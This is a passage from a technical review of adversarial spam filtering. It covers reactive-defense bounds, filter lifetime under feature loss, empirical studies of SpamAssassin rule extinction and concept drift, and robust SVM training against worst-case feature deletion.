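Barth and colleagues compare this with the best fixed division of the budget, which a defender could choose only with complete knowledge. They show that the attacker's average profit per round is higher against the reactive strategy by at most

budget × √(ln E / 2N)

plus a smaller term that shrinks faster. Here E is the number of possible steps and N the number of rounds. With 100 steps and 1,000 attacks, the main term is about 5% of the budget, and four times as many attacks would halve it.

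A reactive defender has an advantage when defenders don't know in advance what the attacker wants. Suppose ten targets are equally exposed but only one is worth attacking. A defender who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly, so the attacker's return on each attack is ten times what it would be against a defender who knew. A reactive defender soon learns from the attacks which target matters, and spends nothing protecting targets that are never attacked.

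The result assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, because a defender who does not survive the first round cannot learn from it. It also assumes that the defender can move the budget without loss, that the defender sees each attack after it happens, and that the game lasts for many rounds. It compares reacting with a plan that stays fixed or, in an extension, changes only a set number of times, so it doesn't show that reacting matches a planner who keeps revising the plan. Even against a fixed plan, Barth and colleagues found an example in which planning does slightly better than any reactive strategy.

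Spam filtering meets some of these conditions. Attacks are frequent, a single spam message in the inbox is rarely a disaster, and users report some of the spam that gets through. The main difference is that the defender in the model can move the budget before every new attack, while a mail operator may need weeks to label messages and retrain, during which spammers keep sending. Redundancy helps the filter survive the first losses during that delay.

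Barth and colleagues also warn against overreacting to the latest attack. In the extreme case, the defender would move the whole budget to whatever the attacker used last and leave everything else open. The mail filters that Dalvi and colleagues simulated illustrate the danger, since words that spammers had abandoned became useful to them again a round later. Barth and colleagues advise considering all past attacks but giving each one exponentially less weight as it ages. However, Katz and Livshits (2016), in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, point out that operators rarely retire a defense because they can seldom prove that it is no longer useful, so false positives and running costs add up. They propose adjusting defenses to evidence of the attacks actually taking place.

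### From lost features to weeks of exposure

Filters A and B illustrate how lifetime and response time combine. Suppose that spammers corrupt one feature every three weeks, always the one whose loss does the most harm, and that the operator needs four weeks to respond. Both figures are invented. Filter A fails at its second loss, in week 6, and filter B fails at its seventh, in week 21.

If the operator begins to respond only when spam gets through, users are exposed for four weeks each time. Suppose also that every replacement is as good as the original was and that spammers wear it down at the same pace. Filter A then protects users for 6 weeks out of every 10, and filter B for 21 out of every 25. The share of time exposed is

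response time / (lifetime + response time)

which is 40% for filter A and 16% for filter B. Reliability engineers use the same formula with average times for the share of time a machine is out of order, as Campbell, Longsine and Atkins (1993), in *Algorithms for Treating Redundancy in Repairable and Non-Repairable Systems*, do in a report for Sandia Laboratories.

In this formula, halving the response time has the same effect as doubling the lifetime. Either change would cut Filter A's exposure to 25% of the time, which is 2 weeks in every 8 with the faster response or 4 weeks in every 16 with the longer lifetime. But if attacks grow while they go unanswered, as the one on Facebook did, the faster response is better, because one four-week exposure does more harm than two exposures of two weeks each.

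An operator can do much better by starting to respond before the filter fails. If the response begins when the first feature is lost, in week 3, the replacement is ready in week 7.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 6 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Exposure if the response starts at failure | 4 weeks in 10 (40%) | 4 weeks in 25 (16%) |
| Exposure if the response starts at the first loss | 1 week in 7 (14%) | none |

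In week 7, filter B has lost only two features and still gives spam a score of 8, twice the threshold. Its operator could have waited until the fifth loss, in week 15, to respond and still had a replacement in week 19, two weeks before the filter fails. If the response starts s weeks after deployment, the exposure is s + response time − lifetime, or zero if that is negative.

In the four phases at Facebook, the defender cannot start this early, because they notice an attack only after it has begun to succeed. With a redundant filter, the defender can do the work of the Detect phase while the attacker is still in Mutate. But the defender must be able to notice the loss of a feature before it lets any spam through. An operator who counts only missed spam sees no difference between filter B on its first day and filter B after six losses, and will not start until week 21.

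How much redundancy helps also depends on how quickly features are lost. Suppose spammers corrupt a feature every three days, while the response still takes four weeks. Filter A then lasts 6 days and filter B 21. Even if the operator starts responding at the first loss, on day 3, the replacement arrives on day 31. Users of filter A are exposed for 25 of those 31 days, and users of filter B for 10. Redundancy still shortens the exposure considerably, but no longer prevents it.

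### Losses in sequence and losses in parallel

All these figures assume that features disappear one at a time at a fixed pace, however many the filter has. Under that assumption, adding features extends the filter's life. Suppose filter B has 20 features instead of 10, each still with a weight of 1. The threshold should rise to 8, because a legitimate message will contain about twice as many of the features by chance. Unaltered spam now scores 20 and gets through after losing 13 features, when its score falls to 7. The filter's lifetime rises from 7 intervals to 13, or from 21 weeks to 39.

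This sequential model suits a single spammer who can make only a limited number of changes a month. But features can also decay independently and at the same time, as when one spammer changes web addresses, another drops a product and a third adopts new software. In this parallel model, a filter with twice as many features also has twice as many that could fail in any given week.

To calculate the lifetime, suppose that each feature lasts for an exponentially distributed time with mean T, which means that its risk of disappearing in the next week does not depend on its age. With n features, each disappearing at a rate of 1/T, the first loss comes after T/n on average. There are then n − 1 features left, so the average wait for the second is T/(n − 1), and so on. If the filter fails at the m-th loss, its expected lifetime is

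T × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − m + 1)]

For filter B, n is 10 and m is 7, so the expected lifetime is about 1.10T. For the version with 20 features, m is 13 and the expected lifetime is about 1.00T. Doubling the features slightly shortens the expected lifetime because the larger filter fails after losing 65% of its features, while the smaller one fails after losing 70%.

Filter A's lifetime depends on which features disappear, so it needs a separate calculation. Feature 1 alone contributes 5 points, so the filter cannot fail while it still has that feature, and it lasts at least T on average. The full calculation gives 1.09T, almost the same as for filter B. Filter A does so badly in the sequential model because a spammer targets its most important features. When features disappear at random, feature 1 is no more likely to go first than any other.

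Besides the expected lifetime, an operator who is about to start retraining wants to know how likely the filter is to fail before the replacement is ready. The last column of the table gives the chance of failure within half of T. If features last 20 weeks on average, for example, that is the chance that the filter fails in its first 10 weeks.

| | Lifetime, losses in sequence | Expected lifetime, losses in parallel | Chance of failure within T/2, losses in parallel |
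|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2 intervals | 1.09T | 29% |
| Filter B | 7 intervals | 1.10T | 5% |
| Filter B with 20 features | 13 intervals | 1.00T | 2% |

Spreading the weight therefore helps even when all the features decay in parallel. The filter doesn't last longer on average, but it rarely fails early, so an operator can replace it on a schedule with less risk of being too late. Filter A's average combines early failures with long survivals.

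Machines with redundant parts show the same effect. Filter B is what NIST's handbook calls an "r out of n" system, which works as long as at least 4 of its 10 parts do. Campbell and colleagues calculate that if two parts with an average life of 50 hours each run side by side, it takes 75 hours on average until both have failed. They would last 100 hours if the second stayed switched off, without wearing out, until the first failed. Campbell and colleagues describe running both at once, and repairing neither until both have failed, as "one of the least effective uses of redundancy".

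Repair makes a much larger difference. In another of their examples, two parts last 50 and 100 hours on average and take 3 and 5 hours to repair. If a crew repairs each part while the other keeps the machine running, the machine runs for an average of 694 hours between failures. Without repairs, their formula gives about 117 hours. By analogy, when a filter's features decay in parallel, adding more features extends its average lifetime only a little, but replacing lost features while the others keep the filter working can extend it a great deal.

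Both models assume that features fail separately. Mesterharm and colleagues also state the assumption that corrupting one redundant feature does not affect the features related to it. If a single change removes five features, the filter fails sooner than either model predicts.

Real spam gives some support to the parallel model. Colbaugh and colleagues compressed about 250,000 word features into 20 combined ones and followed them in mail from January 2001 to July 2003. They plotted one of the combined features by quarter. Its average value in spam moved almost steadily toward its value in legitimate mail, which hardly changed, and they report that the other 19 behaved similarly. This looks like many features weakening together, but a long series of sudden losses of single words could produce the same smooth curve, because each combined feature is a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary.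 To tell the two models apart, researchers have to follow individual features over time.

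## How fast real spam sheds the features that filters rely on

Researchers can use SpamAssassin's rules to track individual features through years of real spam. Each rule tests a message for one sign of spam, such as a subject line in capitals, so it is a binary feature. Researchers can run the filter over an archive of old spam and calculate the share of each month's messages that match a rule. If spammers stop using a technique, the share for its rule falls toward zero.

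### Techniques that die out and techniques that persist

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb tracked the share of spam that triggered each of 495 SpamAssassin tests, using an average of about 39,000 spam messages a month. They sorted the resulting curves into three groups. They called a technique extinct if its share fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and co-existent if spammers kept using it to the end even though filters could detect it. They called curves complex if they mixed these patterns or fluctuated strongly.

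*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) repeated the study with 169,274 spam messages from July 2003 to August 2007. About 101,000 came from one personal mail server. The rest came from a server for about 3,000 school users and had already got past another filter.

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Co-existent | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
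| Complex | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

Both studies put about half of the tests in the extinct group, but this agreement means less than it seems to, because Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method and Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Irwin and Friedman first set aside the tests that fluctuated most. Each remaining test gained points for each month in which it matched any spam and lost points for each month in which it matched none. The final month counted four times as much as the month before it and nine times as much as the one before that. They always classed a test as extinct if it matched no spam in the final month.

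Under this method, a test that never matched a message counts as extinct, even though no spammer abandoned a technique. A technique that fell from 5% of messages to 0.1% can count as co-existent, and so can one that first appeared two months before the end of the study period. The figure of 51% could therefore be too high or too low.

The studies disagree more about the techniques that survived. Irwin and Friedman's share of co-existent tests was more than twice Pu and Webb's, but most of those tests matched fewer than 10% of messages, while Pu and Webb's tended to match more. Irwin and Friedman warn against reading much into such differences. They had only about 3,400 messages a month, from few sources, and used a newer version of SpamAssassin that kept fewer than half of the older version's tests. The school mail also begins only in January 2006, so a change around that date may reflect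 the new source.

The average message in the same study matched about nine tests, so spam of that period usually carried several detectable signs at once. How many of these a spammer would have had to remove to get past the filter depends on the tests' scores.

### Six releases of one filter

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues varied the filter as well as the spam in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million messages from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 through spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. They turned off every rule that relied on outside information such as blocklists, because old copies of the lists were not always available.

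The turnover of SpamAssassin's rules gives a first, rough idea of how fast spam sheds features. In each release, the developers added rules for new techniques and removed rules they no longer considered useful. If a fraction r of the rules remains after t months, and a rule's risk of removal does not depend on its age, a rule lasts t/(−ln r) months on average. The last column of the table applies this formula to the counts from Calais Guerra and colleagues.

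| Period between releases | Rules at the start | Removed by the end | Average life at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 to July 2003 | 655 | 347 (53%) | 1.0 years |
| July 2003 to June 2004 | 591 | 315 (53%) | 1.2 years |
| June 2004 to June 2005 | 463 | 122 (26%) | 3.3 years |
| June 2005 to January 2007 | 500 | 231 (46%) | 2.6 years |
| January 2007 to June 2009 | 636 | 253 (40%) | 4.8 years |

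These figures show how long rules last, which can differ from how long the features behind them last. Developers may drop a rule because another makes it redundant, or leave a useless one in place for years. Still, even the fastest pace here is slow compared with a response time of a few weeks. If features last a year on average and decay in parallel, filter B has an expected lifetime of about 13 months and a 5% chance of failing in the first six months.

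For each filter release, Calais Guerra and colleagues then counted how many of the new rules the average message matched each year. The count peaked around the time of release and then fell for every release except the latest. They conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects a tactic and then use that tactic less. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because developers write rules for techniques that are common at the time, and a technique at its peak usually becomes rarer whether or not spammers know about the rule.

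The most abrupt change followed the release of January 2007. It matched more rules than any other release for over 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Spammers seem to have quickly abandoned the features its rules matched, though the archive also changed at about the same time. Wang, Irani and Pu used the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), and they report Guenter's explanation for a spike in the archive's volume during 2006. One trap had a wildcard address and took in more and more spam, most of it duplicates, until Guenter disabled it. Some of the spam that disappeared in 2007 may have been that trap's mail.

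It is also hard to attribute a spam trick's extinction to a particular filter. In 2003 spammers often broke up words with HTML code. This trick slowly declined from the end of that year, and Pu and Webb's explanation was that filters could detect it. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules for the trick first appeared in the June 2004 release, and they regard this as support for that explanation. But the decline had begun some months earlier, so that release cannot have started it. Other filters may have, since some that Fawcett described in 2003 already removed false HTML tags.

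Most techniques appeared in a smaller share of spam once a release could detect them, but a minority became more common. The table shows some of the largest changes in both directions.

| Technique | Release that first detected it | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid message ID imitating Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
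| HTML without a plain-text version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer gives a name made of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug named in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Old and new techniques also existed side by side. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for 60% of the spam and the 2007 release for more than 15%, while still older releases did best on the remainder. Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages by which releases detected them. One group, with 41% of the archive, was familiar to every release: the 2002 rules caught 57% of it and later ones up to 98%. Another, with 36%, got past the first three releases almost entirely, and the two newest caught nearly all of it. From the sizes of all four groups and the detection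 rates in each, one can calculate that the 2002 rules caught about 30% of the whole archive and the 2009 rules about 87%. (The true figures would be higher with the blocklists switched on.)

A filter updated only for the newest spam can therefore become worse at catching older kinds. Calais Guerra and colleagues found a group of messages, common before 2002, that none of the six releases detected well, probably because an earlier release had made such messages rare and the developers had then dropped the rules that caught them. By 2010 this group was growing slightly again, much as spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation returned to words they had abandoned. Developers who keep updating a filter can maintain its effectiveness, at least for a while. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness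 stayed about the same over two years in which both the filter and the spam changed.

### Quick changes of wording, slow changes of form

Terry Sullivan concluded in 2004 that spam evolves slowly and that its supposed volatility is a myth. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, he applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 spam messages and used principal component analysis, which merges features that vary together into a few composite ones. Two composites kept 86% of the information. The one that stayed constant over time accounted for 70%, and the one that changed accounted for 16%.

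That result is compatible with the extinctions. Spam messages differ a lot from one another at any one time, so changes over time can be a small part of the total variation even while individual techniques vanish. A filter that draws on hundreds of features has to cope with the slow overall change, but one that depends on a single feature, as filter A does, can fail because of a change that barely affects the total.

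Wang and colleagues studied the Spam Archive over a longer period than anyone before them, covering 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013. The wording changed most. Apart from numbers, the ten most frequent terms in June 1998 and the ten most frequent in June 2013 had nothing in common. The 1998 terms came largely from an advertisement for dental plans. They also used a program to group the vocabulary into ten topics. Business news was the leading topic until 2004, and after that the leading topic changed much more often, from software to sex products to newsletters to false account notices.

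Such changes remove many word features at once. The list for June 2008 includes "dass", "kinder", "angst" and "euro". Wang and colleagues interpret "dass" as the name of a fighter aircraft's defense system, but it is more likely the German word for "that", from German-language spam. A filter that had learned only English words would have lost nearly all its word features on that mail at once.

Spammers used the copy fields (CC and BCC) less in 2011–13 than between 1999 and 2004, perhaps because filters had come to treat long lists of recipients as evidence of spam. The use of HTML rose and fell, with peaks in 2003, 2007 and 2009 and low points in 2006 and 2008. The share of spam with links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012. Any model that assumes lost features never return is a poor fit for features like HTML and links, which return every few years.

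On balance, these records support the parallel model better than the sequential one. Many techniques rose and fell during the same years, in different parts of the spam, and nothing suggests that spammers as a group worked through a list. But monthly shares do not show the order of changes within one campaign. A fall from 23% to 1% could mean that many spammers each dropped the technique or that one large sender stopped. The losses were also not all separate. Three of the ten largest declines that Calais Guerra and colleagues list involved faulty message IDs, which a single update to popular mailing software could have corrected.

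### How long a filter trained on old mail keeps working

The loss of features matters to an operator only if the filter as a whole gets worse. Martins da Cruz and Cormack measured this on two people's mail in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (2009) ("ham" is legitimate mail). One mailbox held 160,000 messages from eight months, mostly spam, and the other held about 207,000 from eleven months. They trained a logistic regression filter on one month of mail at a time, going further back each time, and tested it on the last month of each mailbox. The filter's features were all the four-character sequences near the start of a message.

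Martins da Cruz and Cormack first found, unexpectedly, that a filter trained on recent spam and older legitimate mail did worse than one trained on old mail of both kinds. It blocked far too many legitimate messages, even when the legitimate training mail was only a month or two older than the spam, because it had learned to recognize new messages instead of spam. Removing the dates from the headers did not help, because other features, such as mail server names, software versions and the switch to daylight saving time, also revealed a message's age. They found these features by training the same filter to separate old mail from new and looking at what it used.

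Error here is the chance that the filter rates a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. When the spam and legitimate mail used for training were equally old, the error in the first mailbox rose from 0.02% to 0.2% with six-month-old training mail, and was 0.1% at seven months. In the second mailbox it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, a difference well within the margin of statistical error.

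After removing the clues to age, they could also train the filter on old mail of one kind and recent mail of the other. In the first mailbox, old spam with new legitimate mail worked nearly as well as new mail of both kinds, so outdated legitimate mail hurt the filter more than outdated spam did. In the second, old spam was the greater problem for much of the period, and when only one kind of mail was updated, the filter made more mistakes on the other kind.

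By this measure, a filter with a very large number of features can remain useful for most of a year without retraining. The experiments probably overstate the lifetime of a large provider's filter, though, because spammers had no reason to try to evade two people's private filters. The error measure also averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how much spam gets through at the low false positive rate an operator would choose.

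Bhuthegowda's master's thesis, *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018), reports much longer lifetimes. Bhuthegowda trained filters on single years of the Spam Archive and tested them on other years between 2000 and 2016. The filter trained on spam from 2000 became much less accurate after 2001, but those trained on 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on nearly every year. However, all of the legitimate mail came from the energy company Enron and dated from around 2000 and 2001, so the later filters could succeed by detecting that a message was newer than Enron's mail, the same problem that Martins da Cruz and Cormack had discovered. Among the strongest signs of spam in 2015 was "shift_jis", the name of a Japanese text encoding, and Bhuthegowda acknowledges that encodings may be prominent because of the choice of legitimate mail. The rapid decline of the 2000 filter is more believable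 because that year's spam was close in age to the legitimate mail, although the filter also had much less spam to learn from.

*Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) gives more recent figures for phishing. The study used web addresses instead of whole emails, about 10,000 from each of four datasets dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. It described each address by up to 75 features, such as its characters, its domain and whether it redirects. The table gives the share of phishing addresses detected by the study's best classifier, a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote).

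| Training data | Tested on the same year | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | 78.4% | | | 68.9% |

The classifier from 2016 had lost 30 percentage points by 2019, and its false positive rate had risen from 10.8% to 21.4%. But it did better on addresses from 2021 than on those from 2019, which steady decay cannot explain. The datasets came from different collections, so some of the differences may not be due to time.

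Comparing each old classifier with a new one on the same addresses better shows what retraining would have gained. On the 2019 data, the 2016 classifier's detection rate was 27 points lower than that of one trained in 2019. On the 2021 data, the 2019 classifier's rate was only 2.5 points lower than that of one trained in 2021, though it also blocked more harmless addresses. The first classifier was only a year older than the second when tested, so age alone is a poor guide to how much a filter has decayed.

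Fernando and Komninos also recovered part of the loss without retraining. They measured how far each address was from known phishing and known harmless addresses, and reversed the classifier's decision when the address was closer to the opposite class. This raised the 2016 classifier's detection rate to between 74% and 75% in all three later years.

### Why some features persist

Some spammers may not keep up. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that those who send old-fashioned spam either rely on old mailing software and don't know the newer techniques, or believe that the old ones still work. The old techniques may indeed work on people whose mail isn't filtered. Few of the mail servers that Cutwail contacted reported flagging its content as spam, although others may have filtered it without reporting it. Spam traps can't show whether old techniques still get past filters, because they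 accept everything and record only what spammers sent. They also record only the spammers who have their addresses. Image attachments never reached 5% of the messages in Wang and colleagues' data, even though image spam had become a serious problem for filters by 2006.

Other features persist because they are harder to change. Five of the ten most persistent techniques on Calais Guerra and colleagues' list concern the name a sending computer gives when it contacts a mail server. That name depends on the hijacked computer and the software running on it, so rewriting the advertisement doesn't change it. Nick Feamster, a researcher at Georgia Tech, argued in 2006 that spammers could change their content more easily than designers could build filters for it, but that network properties were harder for spammers to change.

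The aged-mail experiments are consistent with this. In the second mailbox, a filter using only the headers did almost as well as one using the whole message, while the error of a filter using only the body rose from 0.02% to 0.1% as its training mail aged. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers kept changing the content of their messages but continued to send them through botnets in much the same way.

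A feature can also lose its value to filters while remaining common in spam, but an archive without legitimate mail cannot show this. For example, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) noticed in *Is Email Business Dying?* that many links in recent spam led to legitimate sites such as Facebook and Google. The spam still contained links, but their destinations had become weaker evidence of spam.

Finally, a spammer who stops changing a template once it passes the filter, as Cutwail's customers could, leaves the low-scoring signs in place. SpamAssassin's developers chose the tests in all these records and gave them very different scores, so many of the surviving tests may be ones that added little to a message's spam score. If so, the average test lasts longer than those a filter depends on most, and these records overstate how long a filter's best features will last. Comparing each test's survival with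 its score would show whether this is true.

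## Training a filter to survive the loss of its best features

A spammer who tests messages against a filter has good reason to first remove the features the filter relies on most. The operator can prepare by choosing weights that still work without those features. Ordinary training does little to produce such weights, because it uses only messages that still have all their features.

### Why ordinary training relies on a few strong features

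Most training methods minimize the sum of two penalties. The first, the loss, is high when the filter misclassifies messages or classifies them correctly by only a small margin. The second, regularization, penalizes large weights, which makes the filter less likely to fit chance patterns in the training mail. The form of regularization affects how evenly the method spreads weight over the features.

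The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. The less common L∞ penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight. Suppose that spam has a value of 1 on one feature and 0.5 on another, that legitimate mail has 0 on both, and that the filter must give spam a score of at least 1. The table shows the weights that minimize each penalty while meeting this requirement.

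| Penalty | Weight of the strong feature | Weight of the weak feature | Spam score without the strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

L1 puts all the weight on the strong feature, because a unit of weight there adds twice as much to the score. L2 uses both features but gives more weight to the stronger one. L∞ makes the weights equal, because increasing the smaller weight doesn't increase the norm until it exceeds the larger. On unaltered spam, the three filters give the same score.

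A sparse filter, one with few features, needs less memory and runs faster, which matters to a provider that wants a personal filter for every user. Sculley and Cormack, in *Going Mini*, trained filters for this purpose with 2 to 64 features, chosen from about a million four-character sequences. The best came close to the accuracy of filters that used the full set, especially when the training labels contained mistakes. They inferred that many of the usual features are redundant or irrelevant. Spam therefore seems to contain plenty of spare evidence, but a filter can ignore most of it and still do well on mail that no adversary has altered.

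Dekel and colleagues built an extreme case of this. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features and flipped a fifth of the labels at random, so those features alone could not bring the error much below 20%. They then added two more features, each an exact copy of the label. A support vector machine (SVM) with an L2 penalty made no errors when they removed one copy from the test data, but had an error rate of 47.7% when they removed both, hardly better than guessing. A filter trained to expect the loss of both copies had an error rate of 22%.

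### The loss after the worst K deletions

Globerson and Roweis changed the SVM's training so that it takes such losses into account. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and treat the threshold as the weight of a constant feature that nobody can delete. A message's margin is then y(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of its features. The SVM uses the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

which is zero if the margin is at least 1 and grows steadily as the margin falls below that. Training minimizes ½‖w‖² + C × (total hinge loss), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and C determines how much the loss counts relative to the penalty.

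Globerson and Roweis replace each message's loss with the largest loss that an adversary could cause by setting up to K of its features to zero:

h(w, x, y) = max over S of max(0, 1 − y Σ wⱼxⱼ), with the sum over every feature j outside S and at most K features in S

Deleting feature j lowers the margin by its contribution, y wⱼxⱼ, so the most harmful set again consists of the features with the K largest contributions. If s is the sum of those contributions, the worst-case loss is

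h(w, x, y) = max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Suppose that the threshold is zero and that the five features of a spam message contribute 1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.3. The margin is 2.2, so the ordinary loss is zero. With K = 2, the adversary deletes the features that contribute 1.2 and 0.6, which reduces the margin to 0.4 and gives a worst-case loss of 0.6. Another filter might spread the weight so that the four positive features contribute 0.625 each and the last still contributes −0.3. Its margin is also 2.2 and its ordinary loss is also zero, but the two worst deletions leave a margin of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. The ordinary loss therefore provides no basis for choosing between the filters, whereas worst-case training favors the second for its lower worst-case loss.

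The formula treats legitimate mail in the same way. In a legitimate message, the largest contributions come from features with negative weights, so the imagined adversary deletes the words that make the message look legitimate. Spammers don't edit other people's mail, but those words can disappear through ordinary drift. Guarding against their loss should also spread the negative weights across more words, which limits how much a spammer can gain by adding a single good word. The model does not directly cover such insertions, because its adversary can only set features to zero.

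### From a game to a quadratic program

Training now contains a maximization inside a minimization, because the adversary responds to every choice of weights. Globerson and Roweis turn this into a single minimization in two steps. They first let the adversary delete fractions of features, as long as the fractions add up to K. This doesn't change the result, because the adversary still does best by deleting the K largest contributions completely.

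The second step uses linear programming duality, by which a maximization of this kind has a matching minimization with the same value. For one message, it is

s = min (Kz + Σ vⱼ), subject to z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼxⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0

Here z is a threshold counted once for each of the K deletions, and vⱼ is the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. In the example, s is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. If z is 0.6, only the largest contribution exceeds it, by 0.6, and the formula gives 2 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. The formula gives 2.2 if z is 1 and 1.9 if z is 0.3, and no value of z gives less than 1.8.

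The solver can now choose the weights, prices and excesses together:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to, for every message i and feature j,

- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ
- zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ
- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0

At the solution, ξᵢ equals the worst-case loss of message i. The training problem is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is also convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

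The program has a separate vᵢⱼ for every feature of every message, so it is practical only up to roughly a thousand messages and a thousand features. For larger problems, a chapter in the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues uses an iterative method. Each round finds the K largest contributions in every message under the current weights, calculates how changing the weights would affect the total loss, and uses the result to improve the weights. Time and memory per round grow linearly with the size of the data, and the method needed a few hundred rounds at most.

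The form of the solution helps explain how this training spreads weight across features. An ordinary SVM's weights are a weighted sum of the training messages, with legitimate ones counted negatively. The robust version uses the same kind of sum, but over messages from which the adversary has already deleted the strongest features. If one feature is the strongest in most spam, the adversary deletes it from most of the spam in the sum, so the feature gains little weight from those messages. Once its contribution equals that of the next strongest feature, the adversary gains equally from deleting either, and in the solution it may delete a fraction of each.

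### What the experiments found

In their toy problem, Globerson and Roweis generated data with 20 features. The rule that produced the labels gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others −2. They trained an SVM and the robust filter, with K = 1, on complete data, then deleted the first feature from the test examples with increasing probability. The SVM's error rose with that probability, while the robust filter's error stayed about the same. During training, the imagined adversary had deleted the first feature from every positive example that had it.

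They then used two collections of real mail. Spambase, a public dataset, has 4,601 messages, 39.4% of them spam, described by 57 terms. The other came from one author's mailbox and has 5,000 messages, 40% of them spam, described by 185 terms. For each collection, they trained on only 50 messages and tested on 300, deleting up to 50 features from the test messages.

On Spambase, the robust filter made fewer errors than the SVM even with no features deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the mail had changed over time or that the SVM had overfitted its few training messages. On the mailbox data, the robust filter did better up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, too little evidence remained for robust training to help, and both filters approached an error rate of 40%, the rate a filter would get by calling every message legitimate.

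These tests are weaker evidence about spammers than they might seem. The test messages lost features at random, although the training had prepared for an adversary who chooses the most harmful deletions. Globerson and Roweis also chose K separately for each number of deletions, using 200 validation messages that had lost features in the same way as the test messages. An operator doesn't know in advance how many features spammers will remove.

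The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues' book reports a larger test without any artificial deletions. It used 4,000 messages from one inbox for training and 7,500 from three others for testing, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. The robust filter, with K = 14, classified 86.63% of the test messages correctly, compared with 77.20% for an SVM. This is strong evidence that spreading the weight helps when the new mail differs from the training mail. But the mail differed because it came from different people's inboxes, so the test did not measure how long a filter would last against spammers reacting to it.

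### One set of deletions for every message

In the other version that Globerson and Roweis considered, the adversary must delete the same K features from every message. The training problem is then

min over w of max over S of [ ‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ Σ wⱼxᵢⱼ) ], with the inner sum over every feature j outside S

This fits gradual loss better, because a feature that spammers abandon across their campaigns disappears from every message.

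For a fixed set S, the problem is about as easy as training an ordinary SVM. Finding the worst set is harder, because the adversary can no longer find it just by sorting the contributions. Suppose that one feature contributes 3 points to messages with a margin of 10, and another contributes 1 point to messages with a margin of 1. Deleting the first feature causes no loss, since the margin is still 7, but deleting the second brings its messages down to the threshold. Features can also be redundant, so that losing either one does no harm but losing both does.

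Trying every possible set is practical only when K is small. Spambase's 57 terms form 1,596 pairs but about 43 billion sets of ten, and Globerson and Roweis found that K often had to be around ten. They instead used the version with separate deletions, which also prepares the filter for combinations of losses that would not occur if features disappeared from all spam at once. This extra protection may reduce accuracy without extending the filter's lifetime.

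### A limit on the largest weight

Dekel and colleagues spread the weight more directly, by limiting the size of each weight. They give each feature j an importance value vⱼ, and the adversary may delete features whose values total at most N. In their experiment with copied labels, each copy had a value of 10 and each ordinary feature had a value of 1. With N = 20, the adversary could delete either both copies or all 20 ordinary features.

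The training method requires a larger margin when more of the features survive. Let N be the total value of the features the adversary can delete, and let P be the total value of all features minus N. A message whose surviving features are worth V in total should have a margin of at least V/P. Suppose there are ten features worth 1 each and N is 6, so P is 4. The margin should be at least 2.5 for an intact message and at least 1 when four features remain. A filter that gives every feature a weight of 0.25, with a threshold of zero, just meets both requirements. A filter with one weight of 1.6 and nine of 0.1 also gives the intact message a margin of 2.5, but the worst six deletions reduce it to 0.4.

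Writing these requirements directly as a linear program (an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) takes one constraint for every allowed set of deletions. For Spambase with N = 6 and equal values, that is more than 36 million constraints per message. Dekel and colleagues use duality, much as Globerson and Roweis do, to get a program whose size is proportional to the number of messages times the number of features. This smaller program is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. Otherwise it is an approximation, and they prove a limit on its error.

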